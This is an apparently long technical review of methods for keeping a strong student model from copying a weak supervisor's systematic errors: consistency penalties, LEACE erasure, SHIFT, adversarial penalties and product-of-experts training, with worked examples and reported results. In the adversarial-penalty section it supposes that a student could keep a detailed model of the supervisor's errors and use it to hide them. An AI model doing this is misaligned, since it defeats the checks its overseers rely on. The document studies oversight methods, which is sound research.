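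Canavan and colleagues also tested something close to the combined objective above. They trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the difficult task and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. They hoped that CCS would find the prominent features and the easy labels would exclude the irrelevant ones. Combinations like this sometimes helped, but not reliably. The supervised part used correct labels, so systematic errors in the labels would make the task harder. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods.

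The CCS recipe itself causes two further problems. First, its normalisation relies on the training set containing many correct and many incorrect claims. If every claim is correct, every "Yes" text is true, and subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes information about truth as well as about the word. CCS did much worse on GSM8K when the training set contained only correct solutions but, surprisingly, did as well as usual or better when it contained only incorrect ones. Second, the confidence term can force CCS to give a confident answer to a question that has no correct one. On a mixture of mathematics and political value judgements, no method was reliably more confident about the mathematics than about the politics.

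### A coherent supervisor who is wrong

The most serious objection to consistency training is that a student that accurately models a coherent but mistaken supervisor passes every consistency test. If the weak labels satisfy all the constraints, a student that copies them exactly has V = 0 and the lowest possible cross-entropy, so exact imitation minimizes the combined loss for every value of λ.

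In the stolen diamond example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, someone who watches the tampered footage concludes that the diamond is in its place, that nobody has taken it and that the camera is working. These answers are false but consistent with each other, so a student that predicts them will not contradict itself, however a developer rewords the question.

Wen and colleagues found a milder example in human labels. In the blog-post task, the labels contained no contradictions, but they were only 60% accurate on the test items. The only constraint was the order swap, which is easy for a person to satisfy, so a penalty based on it would not have corrected any of the errors.

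The usual counterargument is that real supervisors contradict themselves if asked enough questions. Ranking ten replies involves 45 pairwise comparisons, which can be answered in about 35 trillion ways. Only 3.6 million of those, or about one in ten million, are consistent with a ranking, so supervisors who make scattered mistakes will almost certainly contradict themselves. Adding different kinds of question should expose more contradictions, because people who hold a false belief rarely work out all its consequences. For instance, a supervisor who marks long answers as correct will eventually approve two that disagree.

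This argument is reasonable, but detecting a contradiction doesn't reveal which answers are true. With a large λ, a sufficiently flexible student converges on the coherent set of answers closest to the weak labels. The truth is one coherent set, but so is the supervisor's worldview with its contradictions removed, and if the supervisor's errors are systematic, that worldview may well be closer to the labels. In the three-label cycle, the closest set was A, B, C even when the truth was C, A, B. The argument therefore holds only if no false but coherent set of answers fits the supervisor's labels better than the truth does.

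Researchers could test whether consistency training keeps a student from copying its supervisor's mistakes. Supporters would need human labels on many logically connected questions with known answers. They would have to show that contradictions cluster around the wrong labels, that the coherent set of answers closest to the labels is more accurate than the labels themselves, and that a student trained with the consistency penalty copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Higher accuracy alone would not be enough, because it could come from filtering out random noise. Critics would need to find a realistic human misconception that remains coherent as the questions become more numerous and varied, and show that a student still learns it under the penalty.

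So far the evidence favours the critics, mostly because of the Alice and LIAR experiments, but it is indirect. Apart from the paraphrase test, none of these experiments trained a student on a weak supervisor's labels, although AI agents in the 2026 automated search did combine CCS with an order-swap objective. The constraints have also been very simple. An order swap or a negation links only two answers, but the reply to the critics depends on long chains of related questions, where a mistaken belief would be much harder to keep consistent.

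## Erasing supervisor information and penalising predictable errors

A consistency penalty can't keep a student from imitating a supervisor whose errors are consistent with each other, because it doesn't use information about where those errors are. Two related methods do. Erasure removes the information in the student's activations that predicts who labelled an item or whether its label is wrong. The adversarial penalty instead trains a second model, the adversary, to predict the supervisor's errors from the student's answers, and raises the student's loss when the adversary succeeds.

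Both methods draw heavily on fairness research, where developers usually know which information they want to remove, such as a person's sex. Burns and colleagues list adversarial training among the common methods for known biases and describe weak-to-strong training as a particularly difficult case because the bias is unknown. No known experiment applies either method to a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels, so the evidence comes from related problems. Simple arithmetic suggests that the most obvious version of each method can push a student towards imitation.

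### Which information to erase

The labeller's identity is usually a poor target for erasure. If a single supervisor labels every item, there is nothing to erase. If a weak supervisor and a panel of experts share the labelling, the student is not told who labelled each item, so its activations can reveal the labeller only if the two groups received different kinds of item. If the experts labelled a random sample, identity is unrelated to the input. If they labelled the hardest items, erasing identity also removes information about difficulty, which the student may need.

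The same limit appears in work on crowdsourcing. *Adversarial Learning for Chinese NER from Crowd Annotations* (2018) trains a model to mark names in Chinese text and adds a discriminator that identifies the crowd worker behind each annotation. The sentence alone was not enough to identify the worker, so the discriminator also takes the worker's annotations as input. Identity is easier to detect when the prompt contains it, as with models trained to make errors whenever the prompt names a particular person.

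A better target is whether the label is wrong, because a capable student's activations probably contain much of the information needed to predict systematic errors.

### How LEACE works

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes a concept from a model's activations with a single formula. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at predicting a concept if and only if items with and without the concept have the same average activation.

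One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. A linear classifier's average score depends only on the group's average activation. If both groups have the same average activation, every linear classifier therefore has at least as high an average loss as some constant prediction.

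LEACE makes the two averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an activation vector and μ is the average over all items. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the direction that separates the two groups after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the activations already vary equally in every direction, LEACE deletes each item's component along the line between the two group averages. LEACE changes the activations less, in mean squared distance, than any other linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that achieves the guarantee.

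It is important to delete as few directions as possible because each one may hold something useful. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions to erase part-of-speech information from BERT, an older language model. An earlier iterative method removed 360 and still did not erase all of the information.

In their main fairness test, they erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often members of a profession were correctly recognised fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the improvement.

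This is a bad sign for weak supervision, because a student keeps training on the weak labels after the erasure, so the refitted classifier is the more relevant case.

### What survives erasure

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one feature is always 0 when the supervisor's label is right, and is +1 or −1 equally often when the label is wrong. The feature averages 0 in both cases, so LEACE leaves it untouched and no linear classifier can use it. But a classifier that squares the feature can identify every error. A language model has many nonlinear layers after the point of erasure, and any of them could do the equivalent of squaring.

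*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) applied LEACE to language models and found that, in practice, the remaining components still held some information about the erased concept, and that the erasure had damaged some unrelated information. The paper could not determine whether the leftover information was nonlinear or whether LEACE had instead captured spurious correlations in the data.

Removing nonlinear information as well is much harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tried quadratic erasure, and every version it tested backfired, whereas linear erasure with LEACE reliably made the erased features harder to learn.

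That result suggests a more modest use for LEACE, which is to make the supervisor's errors slower to learn. If erasure slowed learning of the errors more than learning of the task, a developer would have more time to stop training before the student learned the errors. Nobody appears to have tried this with weak labels.

Belrose and colleagues extended LEACE to a whole network with a method called concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the second, fit another eraser there, and continue to the last layer. This order is necessary because each edit changes the activations in all later layers. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random directions left it at 0.69. So scrubbing can remove information that the model relies on heavily, but it makes predictions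 much worse when the concept is useful.

They suggest building concept scrubbing into fine-tuning, which is roughly what a weak-to-strong version would require. They leave open whether gradient descent would get around the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly. With weak labels, the training loss would reward that encoding.

### When erasing the errors erases the truth

Even linear erasure can damage the task if the supervisor's errors are associated with the correct answer. Suppose the task is to spot bad items, such as pieces of code with a hidden flaw. Half of the items are bad. The supervisor misses 40% of the bad ones and never objects to a good one, which gives these groups:

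| Group | Share of items | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | Good |
| Bad, caught | 30% | Bad |
| Bad, missed | 20% | Good |

Every wrongly labelled item is bad, as are 30 of the 80 correctly labelled ones (37.5%). A truthful linear score that gives bad items 1 and good items 0 therefore averages 1 on the wrongly labelled items and 0.375 on the correctly labelled ones. LEACE forces these averages to be equal, which rules out the truthful score.

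The scores that do survive have a telling pattern. Let G, C and M be a linear score's average on good, caught and missed items. After erasure,

M = 0.625·G + 0.375·C

On average, the missed items now lie closer to the good items than to the bad ones the supervisor caught. A classifier with its threshold halfway between G and C would label the average missed item good, as the supervisor did. Erasing information about the supervisor's errors has brought the representation closer to how the supervisor judges the items.

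*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this conflict for binary concepts. If the erased concept is associated with the task, no eraser can remove linear information about the concept both overall and within each task class without also removing the linear signal for the task. The variant SPLINCE is designed to preserve the task signal, so it must leave information about the concept within at least one class.

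In their main example, a hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing which patients have a chest tube. Of the 19,237 images, 1,423 show a tube. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with about 11% of those without.

He and colleagues derive how much LEACE should reduce accuracy in such a case. Suppose that, in an idealised version of their model, a classifier ranks a patient with a collapsed lung above one without it 90% of the time when both or neither have a tube. After erasure, it would still rank those pairs correctly 90% of the time, but the figure would fall to about 62% for pairs in which one patient has both a collapsed lung and a tube and the other has neither. Such pairs are common because collapsed lungs and tubes usually occur together.

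The X-ray results also show that a routine check, testing an attacker on the erased representations alone, can make erasure look more successful than it is. After LEACE, tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though this attacker detected them less well than the diagnosis alone would have allowed. This probably also explains the biography result, where the differences within professions partly returned even though gender was linearly undetectable overall.

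He and colleagues' repair, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the averages separately within each class. In the flawed-code example, it would make caught and missed bad items look alike on average, without moving either group towards the good items. It recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost on the X-rays, and kept within-class leakage within a preset margin of LEACE's.

The repair requires both the true class and the concept label for every item used to fit it. With a weak supervisor, this means having a trusted set of labelled examples, probably a large one. He and colleagues show that the squared difference in averages that remains on new data is roughly proportional to the number of activation dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. Halving the difference therefore takes four times as many examples.

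### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

LEACE can erase a concept only if someone has labels for it. SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) instead relies on a person to recognise the unwanted features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, partly with oversight in mind. They cite the concern that a supervisor's approval and genuinely good behaviour might predict the training rewards equally well, in which case the data would not distinguish them.

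Their test reproduces this tie with biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted every label as well as profession did. The goal was a classifier that would also work on female professors and male nurses, without using any labelled examples of either. SHIFT proceeds as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier on activations from the language model, here Pythia-70M.
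2. Use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few mostly interpretable features, to find the features that contribute most to the classifier's answers. This gave 67 features.
3. Have a person inspect the text that activates each feature and the words it promotes. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of them, for example, promoted female-associated language.
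4. Set those features to zero and, optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

They then measured accuracy on a balanced set of biographies. The gender column shows how well the answers predict gender, so a classifier that does not use gender should score about 50% in that column.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
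| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Its performance depended heavily on the choice of features. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used individual neurons because they were too hard to interpret, and removing neurons selected with the help of gender labels worked much less well.

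Gender did not come back during retraining, which is encouraging because it still predicted every training label. But the labels in this experiment were all correct, so profession alone could predict them once the gender features were gone, and recovering gender would have done little to improve the student's fit. A weak supervisor gets some labels wrong. A student that tracks the truth can't fit those labels, so retraining would push it to rebuild the removed features. SHIFT therefore addresses the case where truth and imitation fit the data equally well, which is easier than the case where imitation fits better.

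Human judgement is another weak point of SHIFT. A person could probably recognise that a feature for answer length has nothing to do with correctness, but somebody with a misconception would consider the features behind that misconception relevant and keep them. SHIFT also removes only what the autoencoders capture. In these experiments, the autoencoders failed to account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and anything in that remainder stays uninterpretable.

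### The adversarial penalty

An adversarial penalty doesn't require anyone to identify features. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a predictor alongside an adversary that tries to infer a protected attribute, such as sex, from the predictor's output. To apply the idea to weak supervision, let e be 1 if the supervisor's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. With student f, weak label w and adversary a, the objective is

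min over f, max over a: CE(f, w) − λ·CE(a(f), e)

The adversary minimises its own cross-entropy. The student is trained to fit the weak labels while increasing the adversary's cross-entropy, and λ sets the weight of this second goal.

An ideal adversary's loss equals the uncertainty about e that remains once the student's output is known. For a fixed supervisor, the objective therefore amounts to

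CE(f, w) + λ·I(f; e) + constant

where I(f; e) is the mutual information between the output and the error, or how much the output reveals about whether the supervisor was wrong. It is zero when the two are independent.

Zhang and colleagues implement the two goals in the update to the predictor's weights. Let g be the gradient of the predictor's own loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss. The predictor moves against

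g − (projection of g onto h) − α·h

The projection removes the part of the ordinary update that would affect the adversary, and the last term raises the adversary's loss. For example, if g = (1, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5, the step without the projection is (−0.5, −1), which lowers the adversary's loss when the aim is to raise it. With the projection, the step is (0.5, −1), which raises the adversary's loss and still lowers the predictor's.

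Their toy experiment shows that a model trained this way doesn't necessarily stop using the unwanted variable. The inputs were a protected variable r and a correlated variable u. Before the penalty, the model gave both a weight of about 0.7. Afterwards it gave u a weight of 0.6 and r a weight of −0.6, so it used r to cancel r's influence on u. A student could likewise keep a detailed model of the supervisor's errors and use it to hide them.

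### Where the error labels come from

Training the adversary requires examples of e, but a developer has no complete list of the supervisor's mistakes. A trusted set provides examples, since the weak label is wrong wherever it differs from the trusted one. The developer could also use the trusted labels to train a separate model of the errors, then subtract the predicted errors from the student's answers.

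The trusted set can contain few examples of the supervisor's errors. With the supervisor from the flawed-code example, 1,000 trusted items would contain about 200 errors, but if the supervisor missed only 4% of bad items, there would be about 20. A large student could also get the trusted items right and imitate the supervisor everywhere else, so some of the trusted set has to be held out to check for this.

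Disagreement is a proxy for supervisor error that is easier to obtain. A developer could flag every item on which the weak label differs from the pretrained model's answer, or from a second supervisor's. When two answers to a yes/no question differ, exactly one is wrong. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the pretrained model is 80% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on 38% of items, and the supervisor is wrong on 63% of those. The proxy therefore treats many correct labels as errors. It also misses every mistake they share, which is 20% of the supervisor's mistakes in this example and would be more if both had learned the same misconceptions.

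EleutherAI found that filtering out the labels that disagreed most with a probe did not help its student models, which gives some reason for caution. However, it did not test an adversarial penalty, which would use the disagreements differently.

### A penalty that prefers imitation

Even with perfect error labels, the simple penalty can favour the wrong student. In the flawed-code example, the supervisor mislabels 20% of items, so the uncertainty about e is 0.722 bits before anyone sees the student's answer.

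A truthful student calls half of the items bad. When it says "good", the supervisor was certainly right. When it says "bad", the supervisor was wrong with probability 0.4, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. The answer therefore reveals

0.722 − 0.5 × 0.971 ≈ 0.24 bits

An imitating student calls 30% of items bad, and the supervisor was right about all of them. Of the 70% that it calls good, two in seven are missed bad items, which leaves 0.863 bits. Its answer reveals

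0.722 − 0.7 × 0.863 ≈ 0.12 bits

The truthful student is twice as informative about the supervisor's errors as the imitating student, because those errors occur only on bad items and the truthful student identifies the bad items correctly. It also fits the weak labels less well. The imitating student therefore scores better on both parts of the objective for any λ.

A student can also fall between these two extremes. With a very strong penalty, the best student flags all of the caught items and 37.5% of the missed ones. It then flags 37.5% of both the rightly and the wrongly labelled items, so its answers carry no information about e. Its accuracy is 87.5%, compared with the supervisor's 80%, so the penalty can help up to a point. But this student must be able to tell which bad items the supervisor missed, and it still calls most of them good, because flagging more would make its answers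 informative about e again.

The outcome is worse if nothing in the input distinguishes missed items from caught ones. Plain fine-tuning would then solve the task, because the weak labels still call 60% of bad items bad, so the student's answers would be correct once rounded. A strong enough penalty forces the student to call good items bad as often as it does bad items, which makes its answers useless.

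Suppose instead the supervisor is wrong on 20% of good items and 20% of bad ones, so errors are independent of the truth. If the classes are balanced, neither the truthful student's answers nor the imitating student's reveal anything about e. The supervisor says "bad" half the time whether it is right or wrong, so the penalty can't distinguish the students. He and colleagues use the same structure, called exclusive or (XOR), to show that a representation can be independent of a concept overall and still reveal it completely once the task label is known.

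If only 20% of the items are bad, the penalty works as intended. A supervisor who mislabels a fifth of each class says "bad" on 20% of the items it gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. A student that imitates the supervisor therefore gives answers that carry 0.18 bits of information about whether the supervisor erred, while truthful answers carry none.

### Conditioning on the true class

The natural fix is to give the adversary the correct answer as well as the student's. The penalty then counts only what the adversary learns from the student's answer beyond what the correct answer already reveals. Zhang and colleagues used this version to equalise error rates between groups within each true class, a standard that fairness researchers call equality of odds.

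A truthful answer adds nothing once the truth is known, so it is never penalised. An imitating answer reveals every error, because the supervisor was wrong exactly where its answer differs from the truth. The conditional penalty therefore ranks the two students correctly in all three examples. The figures are bits of information about the supervisor's error:

| Supervisor's errors | Truthful, simple penalty | Imitating, simple penalty | Truthful, conditional penalty | Imitating, conditional penalty |
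|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of bad items, no good items; half are bad | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 20% of each class; half are bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 20% of each class; a fifth are bad | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.72 |

The penalty alone doesn't make the student accurate, since a student that answers "good" to everything also incurs no penalty. The student still has to learn the correct answers from the weak labels. In the flawed-code example, a strong conditional penalty makes the student treat bad items alike, whether the supervisor caught or missed them. The supervisor labels 60% of these items bad, so the student gives each one a 0.6 probability of being bad, which rounds to the correct answer. In effect, the penalty turns systematic errors into random ones. If the supervisor missed 60% of bad items instead, the student would give each one a 0.4 probability of being bad and call them all good.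 The method therefore requires a supervisor who is right more than half of the time within each true class.

This argument also applies to an adversary that reads the student's activations instead of its answers, which would be a nonlinear form of erasure. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that if such an adversary also receives the true label, its best possible score limits how unequal any yes/no classifier built on those activations can be. The limit holds only for an optimal adversary, so a weak adversary's failure to find anything is little evidence that the inequality is small.

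The best direct evidence that the conditional version works comes from census data. Zhang and colleagues predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. Their error rates were:

| Error rate | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% | 36.7% | 44.6% | 43.5% |

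Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between men and women were not statistically significant. But the false negative rates evened out almost entirely because the method made the model worse at recognising men with high incomes. A weak-to-strong student could likewise even out its errors by missing more of the bad items that the supervisor had caught.

Training was also unstable. Zhang and colleagues report that the wrong settings can make it diverge quickly, and that their first models often came closer to satisfying the simple criterion than the conditional one. With the flawed-code supervisor, the simple criterion would favour imitation over truth. Gradually raising the penalty's weight during training helped.

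The conditional penalty may also punish honest uncertainty. If the supervisor errs mostly on hard items and the student is less confident on those items, the student's confidence predicts the supervisor's errors even when its answers don't. The penalty would then push the student to express equal confidence on easy and hard items.

The bigger practical problem is that conditioning on the truth requires a set of trusted labels, and a developer who has one could train the student on it directly. That training would already teach the student to treat bad items the supervisor missed like the ones it caught, and unlike the penalty, it would also provide the right answers. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an adversary can enforce a constraint using a very small sample, which would favour the penalty if it held for supervisor errors. A useful experiment would give both methods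 the same trusted labels and compare how many of the supervisor's mistakes each student copies on new items.

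## Factoring out errors with a bias-only model

Product-of-experts training uses a separate bias-only model to capture the supervisor's errors, whereas erasure and adversarial penalties are meant to hide those errors from the student. Researchers developed product-of-experts training for datasets that have correct labels but contain misleading shortcuts, and most of the evidence comes from such datasets.

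### How the training works

1. Train the bias-only model on the labels, with just enough input or capacity to learn the bias.
2. Freeze it.
3. For each item, add the bias-only model's log-probabilities to the main model's and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Train this combined prediction on the labels, changing only the main model's weights.
4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

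Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, which is where the name comes from. On a yes/no task, let f be the main model's probability of "yes", b the bias-only model's, and c the combined one. Then

log-odds of c = log-odds of f + log-odds of b

and the gradient on the main model's log-odds is c − y, where y is 1 if the label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no".

Suppose the main model is undecided, at f = 0.5, and the bias-only model gives b = 0.9. The combined prediction is then 0.9, so the gradient has size 0.1 if the label is "yes" and 0.9 if it is "no". Ordinary training would give 0.5 in both cases. The main model therefore learns mostly from items that the bias-only model predicts poorly.

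This doesn't simply teach it to contradict the bias. If b is well calibrated, 10% of such items have the label "no", and the pushes in the two directions cancel (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). The main model moves away from 0.5 only if something else in the input predicts which items are exceptions. With enough data and capacity, it ends up at

log-odds of f = log-odds of the label − log-odds of b

so it learns the residual, meaning whatever remains of the labels after subtracting the bias.

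The product loss that Burns and colleagues tried uses the product as the target, whereas this method uses the product as the prediction and keeps the label as the target.

### Known biases

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) tested the method on known shortcuts. One comes from MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Pairs that share many words are usually implications, so models learn to predict implication from shared words. The HANS test checks for this shortcut with pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only half are implications. For this shortcut, the bias-only model was a linear classifier given only measures of word overlap.

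The other tests were similar. Adversarial SQuAD adds a distracting sentence to reading-comprehension passages. TriviaQA-CP contains questions about a kind of entity missing from the training questions. VQA-CP contains questions about images, and the typical answers differ between training and test. Scores are in percent, with the score on the ordinary test in brackets where Clark and colleagues report one.

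| Adversarial test | Plain training | Product of experts | Learned weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, with BERT | 62.4 (84.2) | 67.9 (83.0) | 66.2 (84.0) |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.5 (80.6) | 47.2 (78.6) | 51.8 (75.9) |
| TriviaQA-CP, places | 41.2 (59.3) | 44.4 (60.0) | 47.8 (57.7) |
| VQA-CP | 39.2 | 39.9 | 52.1 |

The plain product raised scores by 3 to 6 points on three tests and hardly at all on VQA-CP, and it usually lowered scores somewhat on the ordinary test. The largest gains came from a variant that multiplies the bias-only model's log-probabilities by a weight that the main model computes for each item.

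A synthetic test shows why the weight can help. Clark and colleagues added a token to MNLI that usually gave away the label, and a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model received only the first token. Without a learned weight, the main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's contribution on items where the first token was unreliable. When used alone, it therefore gave the class the token indicated a probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it about 33%. With a learned weight, the main model could switch off the bias-only model on those items, and the probability was 34.5%.

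But a main model that sets the weight can also keep it close to zero everywhere and learn the bias itself. On one version of adversarial SQuAD, the average weight was only 0.13. Clark and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that forces the bias-only part to make a definite prediction. They chose its strength on the test set, using values from 0.005 to 2. A developer without ground truth could not do that, so the plain product better indicates what the method would achieve with weak labels.

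### A small model in place of a named bias

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, removed the need to specify the bias in advance. Their bias-only model was TinyBERT, a language model with about 4 million parameters, trained on the same data as the 110-million-parameter main model. They expected such a small model to learn mainly shortcuts. To check, they inspected 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got confidently wrong. Most matched two shortcuts that researchers already knew of. In 43%, TinyBERT had predicted a contradiction for a hypothesis that contained a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted an implication for a pair with many shared words.

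The percentages below show accuracy separately for HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer and pairs where it gives the right one.

| Training of the main model | MNLI | HANS, overlap misleads | HANS, overlap helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.5 | 26.7 | 98.1 |
| Product of experts | 81.4 | 56.4 | 81.1 |
| Product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 41.4 | 94.5 |

The gain on the misleading pairs was large, but the main model lost 17 points on the other pairs, so its average on HANS rose only from about 62% to 69%. Adding the ordinary loss back recovered much of the lost accuracy but removed about half of the gain. Results were weaker on reading comprehension, where the score on adversarial SQuAD rose by 1 point and the score on ordinary SQuAD fell by more than 5. In concurrent work, Utama and colleagues used a full-size BERT trained on only 2,000 examples as the weak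 learner and got similar figures on MNLI and HANS.

More recent evidence is limited. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that accuracy on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a model that saw only the hypothesis fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite the title, the training gives an item less weight the more confident the bias-only model is, whether or not that model is right, instead of combining two predictions. Product-of-experts training relies most on items the bias-only model gets confidently wrong, and this method gives those items less weight, so the result is only weak evidence about the original method.

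### When the labels contain the errors

Clark et al. and Sanh et al. trained on correct labels, so when a shortcut gave the wrong answer, the label differed from it and the main model received a large gradient. Training on a weak supervisor's labels does not correct the supervisor's systematic errors in this way, because on those items the label matches the biased answer. The student has to learn the task from other items and apply what it learns to these.

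This invented example again uses a supervisor who favours long answers. Half of the short answers and half of the long ones are correct, and the student can tell which. The last three columns give the probability of "correct" that the student would reach after ideal training with each of three bias-only models.

| Answer | Supervisor accepts | Bias-only model sees length | Bias-only model sees correctness | Bias-only model is the supervisor |
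|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, wrong | 10% | 10% | 13% | 50% |
| Short, correct | 90% | 90% | 34% | 50% |
| Long, wrong | 75% | 31% | 80% | 50% |
| Long, correct | 99% | 94% | 85% | 50% |

A plain student would match the supervisor's rates and accept the long, wrong answers. A bias-only model that sees only length predicts acceptance for 87% of long answers, and subtracting this prediction lowers the student's acceptance rate for the wrong ones to 31%. This works because 87% is the average of the supervisor's acceptance rates for correct and wrong long answers, so it lies between the two. As long as the supervisor accepts correct long answers more often than wrong ones, the student's rate will be above 50% for the correct ones and below 50% for the wrong ones. This holds even if the supervisor accepts most of the wrong ones, in which case the conditional adversarial penalty would fail.

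If the bias-only model is the supervisor itself, it explains every label. Subtracting its log-odds leaves zero for every item, so the student learns nothing (the empty-residual problem). Rounding the weak labels to yes or no is worse, because the student then learns to imitate the supervisor. For example, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.75 and the label is rounded to "yes", an undecided student still gets a push of 0.25 towards "yes", and nothing pushes it back.

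A bias-only model that captures the truth but not the error is the most harmful of the three. In the example, it leads the student to accept most long answers and reject most short ones. The student then classifies two of the four kinds of answer correctly, while a student trained by plain fine-tuning classifies three correctly. The method therefore needs a bias-only model that captures the supervisor's errors and as little of the truth as possible.

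A bias-only model that learns too much can harm the main model, even when the labels are correct. When Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with a 41.4-million-parameter bias-only model, the main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, but 3% on those where it helps and 28% on MNLI, which is below chance for three classes. The main model had largely learned to give the opposite of the easy answer.

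Weak labels also undermine the method's formal justification. Clark and colleagues derive the product by assuming that the biased features carry no information about the rest of the input once the label is known. Systematic labeling errors violate this assumption. In the example, 90% of the short answers that the supervisor accepts are correct, but only 57% of the long ones are. The student's predictions can still be on the correct side of 50%, as the length column shows, but its confidence is no longer reliable.

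### Finding a model of the errors alone

Burns and colleagues observe that most debiasing research assumes a known bias, such as a model performing worse on a minority group, whereas the bias in weak labels comes from whatever the supervisor is not capable enough to judge. They cite some methods that look for biases automatically, including one that retrains on groups of items with high loss. This could backfire with weak labels, since an item can have a high loss because the student has correctly rejected the supervisor's answer.

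Surface features such as length, position or tone are the easiest inputs to choose for a bias-only model, and they carry relatively little information about whether an answer is correct. But they only cover biases that somebody has thought of, and subtracting their effect also removes legitimate evidence. If 80% of long answers are correct, a student that can't judge a particular long answer should guess "correct", but after the subtraction it puts the probability at 50%.

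A developer with a trusted set could train the bias-only model on known errors, but might then subtract too much. In the flawed-code example, the supervisor errs only by calling bad items good, so a model trained on those errors alone would predict "good" for everything. Subtracting that prediction shifts every answer toward "bad". The student may then catch bad items that the supervisor missed, but it will also reject good items it is unsure about. Training on errors alone doesn't show how common they are, so the developer can't tell from it how large the shift should be.

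Another option is to restrict the bias-only model's input, as Mathew did by hiding the premise. If the supervisor judges answers, the model might see the answer without the question. It would then capture the supervisor's preference for confident or polished writing. It would also capture some of the truth, since many false answers are recognisable without the question, and the student would lose that evidence.

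Using a small model trained on the weak labels as the bias-only model avoids having to guess the bias, but what the small model learns depends on the supervisor. TinyBERT was right on 67% of MNLI, so it had learned much of the task as well as the shortcuts. In experiments like OpenAI's, the supervisor is a small model, and a second model of similar size might copy it closely enough to leave almost no residual. With a human supervisor, a small model would probably learn the easy parts of the task before it learned a subtle misconception. Subtracting the small model's predictions would then remove truth and leave the misconception in place, as in the column where the bias-only model has access to correctness. Neither prediction has been tested directly.

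### The closest tests with weak supervisors

No published experiment appears to have trained a student on weak labels in a product of experts with a bias-only model. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a similar problem, in which the supervisor has learned a shortcut such as recognising cows by their pastures. They varied how often the shortcut fails in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. In their regression model, a student with enough weak labels always beats its supervisor if the two rates are equal, but can fail to if they differ, even with unlimited labels.

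Liu and colleagues' remedy does not use a model of the bias. After ordinary training on the weak labels, they retrain the student on the items it is most confident about, using generalised cross-entropy, a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. They report consistent gains over plain fine-tuning across 10 pairs of models on image benchmarks. Selecting the items probably matters, because Burns and colleagues found no benefit from the same loss in their experiments. But like the auxiliary confidence loss, the remedy can reinforce errors the student has already copied.

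The 2026 automated search by Wen and colleagues produced a method that explicitly models the supervisor's errors. It estimates how likely the supervisor is to give each label when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no", given features such as the supervisor's confidence. It combines these rates with the pretrained student's answer using Bayes' rule. Because the error model is conditional on the true answer, it doesn't learn to predict the truth itself, as a bias-only model can.

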